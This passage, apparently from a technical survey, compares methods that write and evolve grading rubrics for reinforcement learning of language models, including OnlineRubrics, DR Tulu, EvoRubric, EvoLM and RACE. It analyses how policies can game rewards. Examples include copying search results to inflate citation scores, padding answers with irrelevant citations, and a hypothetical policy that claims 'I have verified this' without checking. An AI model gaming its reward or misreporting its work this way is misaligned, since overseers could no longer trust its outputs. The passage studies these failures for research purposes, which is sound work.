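Here v₁ to vₙ are the weights of the missing criteria, and S measures how strongly the log-probabilities of answers respond to changes in the policy's parameters. The bound holds because, for any answer, the true reward differs from the rubric's reward by the total weight of the missing criteria that the answer meets. That difference is at most the sum of the absolute values of those weights, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the factor S.

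If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, the bound is 5S, and adding the first criterion lowers it to 2S. This assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly, that the new criterion belongs on the true list, and that its weight is right. If either of the last two assumptions fails, then by the same proof, adding a criterion can raise the bound. If the writer gives the first criterion a weight of 8 instead of 3, the excess of 5 adds to the missing 2, and the bound rises from 5S to 7S. If the writer instead adds a false criterion with a weight of 4, the bound rises from 5S to 9S.

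Even a correct addition can increase the actual error while lowering the bound. For example, a rubric might lack two criteria, +3 for thorough detail and −3 for excessive length, when every answer with the detail is also too long. The two scores cancel, so leaving both criteria out does no harm. Adding only the criterion for detail lowers the bound from 6S to 3S, but the policy then earns points for answers that are too long.

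The assumption about the judge is also strong. Rezaei and colleagues compared several candidate judges with human verdicts on individual criteria. The candidates averaged 0.81 on general questions and 0.77 on expert ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bound applies to raw rewards, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. This is why a criterion with a small weight could determine the limewater update.

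### Gains over human-written rubrics

The experiments trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general questions and 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics. People wrote the initial rubrics, which averaged about 10 criteria for a general question and 18 for an expert one. The table compares training on these rubrics alone with three ways of adding to them. In the one-answer version, o3-mini proposed criteria after reading a single answer instead of a pair.

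| Test | Human rubric only | Plus criteria from one answer | OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | OnlineRubrics, previous step as control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, rubric score | 61.0 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| General questions, win rate | 62.2 | 64.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
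| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.4 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| Expert questions, rubric score | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| Expert questions, win rate | 51.8 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 36.2 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), accuracy | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the human rubric on every test. The version that uses the previous step as control gained 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but only 2.4 after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. Adding one fixed list of general requirements to every human rubric gave a length-adjusted win rate of 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the second version of OnlineRubrics. On held-out questions, where the judge used only human-written criteria, the gain was about 2 points. The lead on GPQA-Diamond was at most 1.9 points, or about four of its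 198 questions. The results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

Rezaei and colleagues attribute the advantage over the one-answer version to comparing pairs of answers. But the single answer came from the initial model, so the rubric writer in that version had no answers from the current policy. Either difference could explain the advantage, which was small on the two rubric scores.

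In a published example about planning a chemical synthesis from glyoxal, the human-written criteria with positive weights total 51 points, and the 13 new criteria add 43. Some of the new criteria repeat existing ones, such as using glyoxal as the starting material, because the merging step compares new criteria only with each other. One new criterion requires a concise answer with only the necessary steps, while others require monitoring procedures, purification, economic analysis and advice on scaling up.

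Most of the list printed for the other version of OnlineRubrics concerns how a protein called NRF1 protects neurons, which has nothing to do with glyoxal. The list may have ended up in the wrong figure. If the judge had used these criteria in training, most of them would have done little harm, because no synthesis plan could meet them and so they would have cancelled out of the advantages.

### DR Tulu: criteria from searches and bad habits

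In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model for "deep research", which means searching the web and scientific papers over several steps and writing a long report with citations. A language model may lack the knowledge to write a good rubric for such a report from memory, so before training the team ran a search on each question and had GPT-4.1-mini write criteria from the results. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout training.

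Searching made the criteria more specific. Shao and colleagues count a criterion as assertive if it states what an answer should contain, for example by naming two benchmarks instead of asking for a discussion of benchmarks. A language model classified 22% of the criteria written without a search as assertive, compared with 56% of those based on the initial search and 52% of those added during training. It rated the factual accuracy of the assertive criteria at 0.94, 0.97 and 1.00 respectively. It was told not to mark down claims it could not verify, so the perfect score does not mean it confirmed every claim.

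During training, the policy writes eight reports on each question. GPT-4.1 reads them, along with the searches behind them and the current rubric, and proposes one to five new criteria, or none if the rubric already covers everything. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that have newly appeared in the policy's reports. Negative criteria penalise behaviour such as copying search results word for word to make the citations look accurate, or adding irrelevant statements with citations to earn the separate citation reward.

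In a small demonstration, the team trained Qwen3-8B without search tools on a single request for a survey paper. The only initial criterion was that the answer mention the first paper on the topic. Some answers contained Python code for analysing survey data. In the run with added criteria, one of the new criteria penalised irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained code as training went on. This shows that the mechanism can work, but almost any reasonable rubric would have improved on that one initial criterion.

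To limit the list's length, the system drops every added criterion on which all eight reports got the same score, then keeps the five whose scores have the highest standard deviation. For a criterion that reports either meet or fail, the standard deviation peaks at 0.5, when four reports meet it and four do not. It is only 0.33 for a serious error that occurs in one report out of eight, so the rule tends to discard checks for rare faults. The rule also discards penalties that have worked. Once no report contains code, the criterion against code has a standard deviation of zero and is dropped, and GPT-4.1 would have to write it again if code reappeared.

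The ranking also favours criteria that the judge cannot apply consistently. If a criterion were so vague that the judge's verdicts were as random as coin tosses, its standard deviation would be at least 0.48 in 71% of groups. A sound criterion that six of the eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.43 and would usually rank lower. Luck in searching can also raise a criterion's standard deviation. When Shao and colleagues sent the same queries to Google twice in quick succession, the two sets of top ten results shared fewer than eight on average. A criterion that requires one particular fact may therefore partly reward reports whose search happened to find it.

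### What the added criteria contributed

Shao and colleagues first compared three kinds of fixed rubric by training a model for 500 steps with each. Before training, the model averaged 54.7 across four benchmarks of long answers. Using one general rubric for all questions raised the average to 54.8, question-specific rubrics written without a search raised it to 55.6, and search-based rubrics raised it to 56.7. Nearly all the improvement came from a test on scientific literature that also grades citations, where search-based rubrics raised the score from 73.4 to 82.8. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the model scored lower after training with any of the three.

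They then tested the effect of adding criteria during training. Over 2,500 steps, a run with only the fixed search-based rubrics fell increasingly behind one that also added criteria, by up to 2 points on an average of three benchmarks. After 4,000 steps, the final model averaged 65.6 on the four benchmarks, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning, so changing the rubric seems to account for only a small part of the gain. A full run took 70 days, which helps explain why the team did not repeat it.

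The method also worked without a stronger model to write and apply the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, replaced both GPT models, 1,000 steps of training raised the score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the original setup.

Shao and colleagues also argue that the rubrics, not the citation reward, drove the gains. They split a run at step 650 and switched the citation reward off in one branch. By step 1,300, the branch without the reward averaged 61.2 and the branch with it averaged 60.6. But both branches had trained with the reward until the split. The main run also went without the reward after step 650. Its citation quality later fell, and the team restored the reward for the last 650 steps.

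Training reward was a poor predictor of benchmark scores across runs with different starting points. The model that started without fine-tuning on example reports earned a higher reward than the fine-tuned one but scored much lower on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that it learned to write what the training judge scored highly, or that the judge relied on superficial features because all the early answers were weak. Within a single run, rewards and benchmark scores usually rose together.

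### EvoRubric: one model writes answers and criteria

In DR Tulu and OnlineRubrics, a separate model with frozen weights writes the criteria. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the policy both to answer questions and to write the criteria. (EvoRubrics, in the plural, is a different system.) The policy is Qwen3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters. Before training, a frozen copy of it writes two to eight base criteria for each question, and these never change.

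At each step, the policy writes eight answers to a question. It then reads the answers, the base criteria and any criteria in memory, and writes four alternative sets of up to ten new criteria. The checker, a frozen copy of the initial model, rejects criteria that are false, impossible to measure, redundant or trivial, or that reward length or an irrelevant style. The judge, a much larger frozen model called GPT-OSS-120B, applies the remaining criteria to all eight answers.

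Each set now gives every answer a score. To measure agreement, the system correlates each set's eight scores with the average scores from the other sets. A set counts towards the answers' rewards only if its correlation is above 0.2, and only the set with the highest correlation can add its criteria to memory. The memory holds up to ten criteria per question. The system drops criteria on which all the answers do well and, when the memory is full, the oldest ones.

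The policy's reward for writing criteria depends mainly on the share that pass the checker, the share that separate the answers, and how well the set agrees with the other sets. An answer's reward is its score on the base criteria plus its score on the new and remembered ones. The system computes advantages separately for answers and criteria, then uses both to update the same weights.

Guan and colleagues trained each version three times and scored the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in training. Across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, the 8B model averaged 56.28 with EvoRubric, 52.90 with fixed rubrics, and 53.19 when a frozen model of the same size wrote new criteria during training. The 14B model averaged 61.13, 59.05 and 59.07 under the same three conditions. Adding the frozen model's criteria therefore improved on fixed rubrics by only 0.29 points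 for the 8B model and 0.02 points for the 14B model.

With GPT-4.1 as the outside writer, the 8B model scored higher on both medical tests than it did with the frozen writer, by 2.72 points on HealthBench and 1.19 points on LLMEval-Med, a clinical test in Chinese. Compared with fixed rubrics, though, only the HealthBench score improved, from 38.89 to 42.25, while the LLMEval-Med score stayed at about 53. EvoRubric reached 45.13 on HealthBench and 53.75 on LLMEval-Med. It has several parts besides a trained writer, and the next table shows how the 8B model scored when Guan and colleagues removed them one at a time.

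| Part removed | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (full system) | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| Training in writing criteria | 41.58 | 49.93 |
| Reward for separating answers | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| Agreement between sets | 40.80 | 50.16 |
| Memory | 42.26 | 52.41 |
| Checker | 43.13 | 47.81 |
| All training (original model) | 34.19 | 49.25 |

Every part helped on both tests. Without the checker, the model's HealthBench score still rose by almost 9 points, but it did worse on LLMEval-Med than before training, so testing on HealthBench alone would not have shown the decline.

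The improvement was less clear in human evaluation. Three annotators compared the answers that EvoRubric and the version with a frozen writer of the same size gave to 50 medical questions. They preferred EvoRubric overall in 42% of cases and the other version in 28%, a lead of seven questions that could be due to chance. EvoRubric was clearly ahead on conciseness and relevance, almost level on factual correctness, and slightly behind on completeness.

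### Does agreement show that criteria are valid?

Checking whether the sets agree is a sensible way to catch one-off errors. If one set contains an odd requirement that upsets the ranking of the answers, the other three probably will not contain it. But the same model writes all four sets, given the same answers and existing criteria, so any systematic error it makes is likely to appear in all of them.

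Suppose answers A and B are long and vague, while C and D are short and accurate. Three of the four sets reward length, and the fourth rewards accuracy.

| Set | A | B | C | D | Correlation with the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (length) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.86 |
| 2 (length) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 3 (length) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.96 |
| 4 (accuracy) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.99 |

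The system would exclude the only good set and take the next criteria for the memory from a set that rewards length. The policy would also earn more reward for writing criteria like those in the majority. In educational measurement, agreement shows reliability, meaning that repeated assessments give similar results, but not validity, meaning that they measure the right thing.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not establish correctness, and their experiment without the checker supports this. Agreement between sets still decided which criteria entered the memory, but after four passes through the training data, annotators judged 75 of the 192 criteria in memory (39%) invalid. With the checker, they judged 8 of 157 (5%) invalid. The sample covered only 20 medical questions, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

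The checker's weights never change, so it cannot drift along with the policy. But it is a copy of the model the policy started from, so an error already present in that model could pass both the checker and the test of agreement. The checker's verdicts matched the annotators' 78.5% of the time for the 8B model and 81.2% for the 14B model. Checking against a source outside the model, such as the searches in DR Tulu, would be a more independent test, although web pages contain errors too.

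### What stays fixed as criteria accumulate

All three systems keep their initial criteria and the judge's weights fixed. They differ in where those criteria come from, how they check new ones, and what they carry over when a question comes up again.

| | OnlineRubrics | DR Tulu | EvoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent criteria | Written by people | Written from search results | Written by the initial model |
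| Writer of new criteria | o3-mini, frozen | GPT-4.1, frozen | The policy, in training |
| Check on validity | None beyond the writer's instructions | None beyond the writer's instructions | Frozen copy of the initial model |
| New criteria carried over | None | Up to 5 per question | Up to 10 per question |

The published algorithm for OnlineRubrics starts every step with an empty list of added criteria. An added criterion, whether mistaken or useful, therefore affects one update to the policy and then disappears unless o3-mini proposes it again. DR Tulu and EvoRubric can reuse criteria they have found, but a criterion may be out of date by the time its question returns. In DR Tulu's main run, a question took about 276 steps on average to return.

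The criteria in EvoRubric's memory also got worse. For the 8B model, the share of invalid criteria rose from 1% after the first pass through the data to 5% after the fourth. The rule for dropping criteria may contribute, because it removes a clear and reasonable criterion once every answer meets it but can keep a confused one on which the judge's verdicts remain mixed.

Duplicates increased faster than errors. After the first pass, 18 of the 185 criteria in memory were valid but duplicated another criterion, and after the fourth, 31 of 157 did. The memory rejects a new criterion as a duplicate only if the wording is identical, so a paraphrase can enter, and the policy then earns credit twice for the same quality.

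EvoRubric limits the influence of a long list by scoring the base criteria and the evolving ones separately, each on a scale from −1 to 1. OnlineRubrics has no such limit, and in the glyoxal example the additions carried 46% of the positive weight. Even with separate scales, the base score drops out of the advantages once all the answers meet the base criteria, so the new criteria alone determine which answers the policy learns from. The base criteria still lower the score of an answer that stops meeting them, so they are better at preserving what the policy has learned than at guiding further learning.

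## Learning to write criteria from a model's own progress: EvoLM

EvoRubric rewards a rubric writer partly for agreeing with other samples from the same model. EvoLM, published in May 2026, rewards the writer when its rubric leads the judge to score the policy's current answer above one from earlier in training. It uses no human labels of the answers and no stronger model.

Qwen3-8B is both the policy and the rubric writer, with a different prompt for each role. It trains for 50 steps on answering questions, then 50 steps on writing rubrics, and keeps alternating for 1,000 steps. The questions come from Tulu 3, a public collection for general-purpose training. The judge is a much smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B. It reads the question, the whole rubric and one answer, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

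In an answering phase, the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each question, and GRPO uses the judge's scores for the answers as usual. In a rubric phase, the model writes eight rubrics for each question, and GRPO compares the rubrics instead. The model writes each rubric from the question alone, so it cannot tailor a criterion to a particular answer.

### The reward for a rubric

To score a rubric, the system takes a pair of answers, one of which it treats as better. The judge scores both under the rubric, and the writer receives

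reward = 0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the other) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

A valid rubric needs at least two criteria, each with a description and a positive weight, and the weights must add up to roughly 1. If the judge gives the better answer 0.9 and the other 0.4, the margin is 0.5 and a valid rubric's reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. If the two scores are reversed, the reward is −0.05. If they are equal, a valid rubric still gets 0.3, so a malformed rubric needs a margin above 0.43 to get a higher reward.

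The format term matters only while some of the eight rubrics are malformed. Once all eight are valid, the 0.3 and the factor of 0.7 cancel out of the GRPO advantages, and the writer learns only to widen the margin.

EvoLM's developers describe this as a variational objective, which in outline works as follows. Suppose that whether answer A beats answer B depends on a rubric that nobody observes. Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity a latent variable. The chance that A wins is then an average over all possible rubrics r:

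P(A beats B) = sum over r of P(r) × P(A beats B under r)

Training should make this chance high when A is the better answer. Nobody can add up every possible rubric, so training raises a lower bound instead, using only rubrics that the writer produces:

log P(A beats B) ≥ average of log P(A beats B under r) − distance of the writer from P(r)

The bound holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. GRPO's small penalty for moving away from a reference model plays roughly this role in training.

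The remaining step links the judge's scores to the chance of winning. In the common Bradley–Terry model, that chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.50 for a margin of 0 and 0.62 for a margin of 0.5. A wider margin therefore raises the bound. EvoLM rewards the margin itself, which is simpler but not equivalent. Under the logarithm, moving from a margin of 0 to −1 lowers the bound more than moving from 0 to +1 raises it, whereas EvoLM's reward treats the two changes as equal and opposite.

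The derivation assumes that A is the better answer. If the labels are wrong, the same training teaches the writer to justify them.

### Three sources of pairs

EvoLM tests three ways of making pairs without human labels. **Temporal contrast** pairs the policy's current answer with one it gave to the same question 20 to 100 policy steps earlier, and counts the current one as better.

With the **inferred question** method, the model reads an answer, guesses the question, and answers its guess. The original answer counts as better than the new one because the guessed question usually leaves out part of the original. Given an answer to "Explain tides to a six-year-old in three sentences", the model might guess "What causes tides?", and its new answer would not take the child's age or the length limit into account.

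For a **rubric-conditioned** pair, the model answers once with the rubric in its prompt and once without, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better. This is nearly circular, because even a rubric that required a proverb in every paragraph would do well. The model could follow it, and the judge would detect the proverbs.

Policies trained with temporal contrast averaged 69.3% on the twelve tests, compared with 68.6% for each of the other two methods and 67.8% for a mixture of all three. The paper's text conflicts with its ablation table on which method was the default, but the table and the list of training settings both mark temporal contrast as the main configuration.

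*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models whose test suite EvoLM borrows, uses a method similar to temporal contrast but has a firmer basis for ranking the answers. Its preferred answer comes from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and its rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Any single pair may be ranked wrongly, but the larger model is known in advance to be much more capable. EvoLM's two answers come from the same model at most 100 policy steps apart, and the only reason to think the later one is better is the assumption that the training in between improved the model.

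### When the later answer is not better

Suppose the small judge gives credit for checking a result whenever an answer ends with "I have verified this", even if the policy checked nothing. The policy learns to add the phrase, which appears in 20% of earlier answers and 80% of current ones, while the share of correct answers rises from 70% to 75%.

For a criterion that an answer either meets or fails, the average contribution to the margin is

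weight × (share of current answers that meet it − share of earlier answers that meet it)

If each criterion has a weight of 0.5, the one for verifying the result contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the writer's reward, and the one for correctness contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The criterion that the policy is gaming therefore contributes twelve times as much. If the share of correct answers had instead fallen to 65%, the correctness criterion would contribute −0.025, and the writer would learn to omit it while the answers were getting worse.

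This can happen even without gaming. The margin favours whatever has changed most between the two answers, and style can easily change more than quality. The writer never sees the answers, so it is unlikely to pick up an oddity of one pair, but it can learn a habit that runs through all the policy's answers.

The pressure fades after another hundred policy steps, because the earlier answers then contain the phrase too and the criterion no longer widens the margin. But the writer earns no reward for penalising the phrase unless the policy happens to be using it less.

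Screening the criteria could help. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, 2026) validates each proposed rubric before adding it and rejects those that fail to separate answers, are too specific or concern only style. EvoLM checks a rubric's format but accepts any criterion that widens the gap.

It is hard to tell from EvoLM's results whether its later answers were better, because the main table has no row for the untrained policy. *Olmo 3* gives scores for the original Qwen3-8B on eleven of the same twelve tests. EvoLM's policy scores higher on two of them, the coding test HumanEval+ (86.2 against 80.2) and PopQA, which asks about obscure facts (30.5 against 24.3). It scores lower on the other nine, sometimes by a fraction of a point, but by 18 points on AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test.

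This comparison is rough, because the Olmo team removed the model's reasoning before scoring and EvoLM's developers apparently did not. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, EvoLM scored 37.7, but a re-run in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* scored 77.6 when only the final answer counted. The same difference in scoring could explain some or all of the apparent loss on AlpacaEval. Even if it does, the figures do not establish the improvement that temporal contrast assumes.

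A test with expert rubrics gives more direct evidence that the rubric writer learned something about quality. GPT-4.1 graded answers from two stages of DR Tulu's training against the expert rubrics in HealthBench and ResearchQA. The small judge, using EvoLM's rubrics, ranked pairs of these answers in the same order as GPT-4.1 58.4% of the time on HealthBench and 59.3% on ResearchQA. With rubrics from the untrained writer, the figures were 53.0% and 57.2%.

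The gain is encouraging because EvoLM had not trained on such long research answers, but it is small on a test where guessing would get about half the pairs right. Keeping only the HealthBench pairs whose expert scores differed by more than 0.1 raised EvoLM's accuracy to just 59.0%, so closely scored pairs were not the main source of its errors.

### Criteria that contain the answer

One of the developers' test questions asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The length and width must add up to 24, and their product is largest when both are 12, so the answer is 144.

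The untrained Qwen3-8B wrote five criteria worth 0.20 each: applying the perimeter formula, expressing the area in one variable, using a method to find the maximum, calculating it correctly, and explaining that the best rectangle is a square. After training, the model wrote three. One, worth 0.80, requires "the correct maximum area of 144, derived from the given perimeter of 48". The other two are using the formulas correctly, worth 0.15, and giving a logical explanation, worth 0.05.

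The next table scores three invented answers under both rubrics, assuming that the judge treats every criterion as met or not met.

| Answer | Untrained writer's rubric | Trained writer's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution ending in 144 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "144", with no working | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Full solution with a slip at the end, giving 124 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The two rubrics rank the incomplete answers in opposite orders. The trained writer's rubric in effect solves the problem for the judge, which can easily check whether an answer contains 144. A teacher might prefer the untrained writer's rubric because it rewards sound reasoning, but a judge with 1.7 billion parameters may not be able to assess whether a derivation is sound.

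That only helps if the writer solves the problem correctly. Suppose the writer had squared half the perimeter and put 576 in the rubric. The correct answer, 144, would score 0.20 even with good working, and a bare "576" would score 0.80. The policy shares its weights with the writer, so it would probably tend to make the same mistake. If six of eight answers were 576 and two were 144, GRPO would give the wrong answers an advantage of 0.58 and the correct ones −1.73, so training would push the policy strongly away from the right answer.

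The next rubric phase might not repair the error. If the policy has learned to produce 576 where some of its earlier answers had 144, temporal contrast rewards the rubric writer for keeping the wrong value.

The danger seems limited in school and competition mathematics. EvoLM's policy answers about 95% of questions correctly on both GSM8K and MATH, so the values it writes into rubrics for similar questions are probably right most of the time. It answers only about 30% of PopQA questions correctly. If it wrote expected answers into rubrics for questions like those, most would be wrong.

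The extra detail can also introduce small errors. At step 500, the main criterion for the rectangle stated that 144 is "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2". Half the perimeter is 24. Dividing it by 2 and then squaring gives 144, but squaring first and then dividing gives 288. The criterion would contradict itself if a judge read it the second way.

### How much of the change came from training

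The developers compared rubrics for 100 fixed questions and used text patterns to classify each criterion. They counted any criterion of 40 characters or fewer, such as "Keyword Frequency", as a mere label.

| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | EvoLM, step 100 | EvoLM, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria per rubric | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Average length in characters | 57 | 73 | 59 | 112 |
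| Contain a specific expected value | 6.9% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 19.3% |
| Check an explicit constraint | 7.7% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% |
| Labels only | 21.9% | 3.6% | 23.5% | 0.3% |

The criteria clearly became longer and more concrete. Length alone explains some of the added concreteness, since a longer criterion cannot count as a label and has more room for a number. But the share of criteria with a specific value rose 2.8-fold between steps 100 and 1,000, while the average length rose only 1.9-fold. These figures don't measure whether the values are correct. The re-run in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* found a weaker shift. Only 14.5% of its criteria had specific values and 11.8% were still labels, and its rubric for the rectangle apparently did not state the area.

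The prompt called for the embedded answers that the developers attribute to training. Its instructions were to identify a "dealbreaker" criterion, with "the answer is equivalent to XXX" as the suggested form for mathematics and a recommended weight such as 0.8. At step 100, the rubric for the rectangle problem already contained 144, with a weight of 0.80. In a run without the dealbreaker instruction, the share of criteria with specific values rose only from 5.1% to 7.3%, while the number of criteria per rubric grew from about 5 to 11. That run apparently also used a simpler reward, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, training seems to have strengthened a strategy that people had suggested in the prompt.

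The strategy often helps on tasks with explicit constraints. One request was for a three-paragraph summary that uses the word "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph and avoids "obsolete" and "manual". The untrained writer's rubric had criteria such as "Exclusion of Forbidden Words" but didn't list the words. The trained writer's rubric included the forbidden words, the keyword and the required count, so the judge had less to work out.

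In other published examples, the rubric moves away from the request. In one, a user describes a constant sense of dread and asks for help understanding it. At step 100, explaining the feeling had the largest weight, 0.40, and empathetic language had 0.30. By step 1,000, coping strategies had a weight of 0.60 and tone only 0.10. The user hadn't asked for coping strategies, though many people would welcome them.

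Another user wanted a 500-word article from the perspective of an Austrian Muslim woman, with placeholders for anecdotes, quotes and hypothetical scenarios. The rubric at step 100 had a criterion for the word count, but the one at step 1,000 did not. The later rubric covered the placeholders in more detail and partly counted them twice. The developers present this as an example of a rubric that uses fewer criteria without losing any specificity, but a policy trained on the later rubric would have no incentive to keep to 500 words.

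### Where the policy gained

The main comparison is between versions of Qwen3-8B trained with different sources of reward. All the rubric-based rewards in the table below use the same small judge. The RewardBench 2 column shows how well each reward identifies the best answer in a fixed collection, and the other columns show how the trained policies performed.

| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | Average of 12 tests | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval |
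|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 | 86.2 | 42.2 |
| Writer trained first, then frozen | 46.0 | 68.3 | 80.2 | 35.1 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B as writer | 26.2 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4.1 as writer | 36.6 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| Skywork reward model, without a rubric | 86.4 | 59.7 | 47.9 | 28.3 |

EvoLM has the highest average, but two coding tests account for its whole lead over the untrained writer. It is 12.5 points ahead on HumanEval+ and 10.1 on MBPP+. Across the other ten tests, it is 0.2 points behind on average. The original model scored 80.2 on HumanEval+ in the *Olmo 3* evaluation, so part of EvoLM's advantage may come from avoiding a loss caused by training with the other rubrics.

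Of the twelve tests, AlpacaEval is the closest to the tasks that rubrics are meant for, since a program can check the answers on the other eleven. EvoLM scored 3.7 points lower on AlpacaEval than the policy trained with rubrics from the untrained model. According to *Olmo 3*, AlpacaEval scores vary by about 1.2 points between repeated evaluations, so the gap is probably more than measurement noise, although a second training run might have changed it.

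The one-point lead over sequential training is also weaker evidence for co-evolution than it seems, because the sequential writers learned from inferred-question or rubric-conditioned pairs, while EvoLM's main run used temporal contrast. When the source of pairs is the same, training the writer and policy in turns leads by 0.6 points with inferred-question pairs (68.6 against 68.0) and by 0.3 points with rubric-conditioned pairs (68.6 against 68.3).

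Differences of this size can disappear between versions of the study. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, an earlier version that rewarded the writer only for whether the ranking was right or wrong, reported an average of 70.0 with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge. The May version reported 67.9 with a judge of the same size. The averages for larger judges show no consistent trend: 66.5 with 4 billion parameters, 67.1 with 8 billion, 69.0 with 14 billion and 67.7 with 32 billion. The developers suggest that large judges can work with vague criteria and so put less pressure on the writer, but this would not explain why the 14-billion judge led to a higher average than the 4-billion one.

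The finished rubric writer transferred to policies that had taken no part in its training. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2 when trained with the frozen writer's rubrics and 64.4 with GPT-4.1's. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9 and 45.7, respectively. The rubrics' usefulness therefore cannot have depended entirely on adapting to one policy's answers.

### Accurate rubrics and useful rewards

The developers report that EvoLM's rubrics outperform GPT-4.1's by 25.7% on RewardBench 2, where most questions require picking the best of four answers. This is a relative gain, with accuracy of 46.0% against 36.6%, a difference of 9.4 points. On JudgeBench, which uses pairs of answers, the overall scores were 43.4% for EvoLM and 42.0% for GPT-4.1. EvoLM scored slightly below GPT-4.1 on RewardBench 2's questions about precise instructions (30.6 against 32.6), even though its rubrics contained far more explicit constraints.

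Part of the gain depends on which model judges with the rubric. With Qwen3-8B as judge, training the rubric writer raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 39.7% to 62.4%. With Mistral-7B, a model from another family, accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 30.1% to 28.7%, although it rose on JudgeBench. The writer seems to have learned, in part, to write criteria in a form that Qwen models can easily apply.

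A rubric's accuracy on such benchmarks was a poor guide to its value in training. The Skywork reward model, which gives an answer a single score without written criteria, was by far the most accurate on both benchmarks but produced the worst policy. Rubric-ARM, a rubric system trained on human preference data, reached 56.1% on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it averaged 67.5, the same as the policy trained with the untrained rubric writer.

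Such a gap can arise because a benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, often with large differences in quality, whereas the reward in training has to distinguish between eight answers from the same policy. The policy then changes to exploit the reward's errors. The developers suggest that such over-optimisation explains Skywork's result. The gap of almost 10 points is too large to dismiss as noise, but it comes from one reward model in one training set-up, so it does not show that accuracy is irrelevant.

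The developers go further and state that in every group of ablations, the variant with the highest RewardBench 2 score never trained the best policy. Their table supports this in five of the seven groups. Another group compares one shared model with separate models for the two roles, and the policies tie at 69.3. The remaining group compares base models, and Qwen3-8B has both the highest RewardBench 2 score and the best policy, though this may only reflect a stronger starting point.

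All seven groups also include the same run of the default configuration, which scored 46.0 on RewardBench 2 and had a policy average of 69.3. If luck added a point to that run's policy score, the default would come out best in most groups while some other variant led on rubric accuracy, which is the pattern the developers found. Repeating the default run a few times would show how much of the pattern remains.

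The reward ablation raises the question of how much the rubrics matter. With the simple right-or-wrong reward, only 23% of rubrics had a valid format by the end of training, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 37.9%. Adding the margin and format terms raised these figures to 99% and 46.0%, but the policy's average score stayed about the same, at 69.5 with the simple reward and 69.3 with the full one.

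## When rewards stop separating answers: RACE

EvoLM changes roles every 50 steps, whether or not its rubrics still separate the policy's answers. RACE, published in October 2026, uses the scores to decide when to switch. The paper first measures how often a fixed schedule leaves the policy with nothing to learn from.

The RACE paper trained Qwen3-8B as in EvoLM, with policy and rubric phases of fixed length. At five points in the run, it used the same 100 prompts to count the answer groups in which every answer got the same score.

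| Step | Groups with identical scores | Rubrics in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

The policy's average on five tests barely changed between step 500 (60.8) and step 1,000 (61.0). The jump to 44% appeared only after step 800, so it cannot explain much of this lack of progress. One of the five tests, GSM8K, also had little room to improve because its score was already about 96%.

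Malformed rubrics may account for some of the jump in identical scores, since they may give a judge little basis for scoring. Between steps 800 and 1,000, the share of groups with identical scores rose by 15 percentage points while the share of valid rubrics fell by 13. Formatting can't be the whole explanation, because at step 600 only 1% of rubrics were malformed and 27% of groups still had identical scores.

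The re-run may also not reproduce the original faithfully. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reported that 99% of rubrics were valid at step 1,000. Its system also discards tied groups and keeps sampling until it has 64 questions with unequal scores, so ties take extra computing time but do not lead to updates with no training signal.

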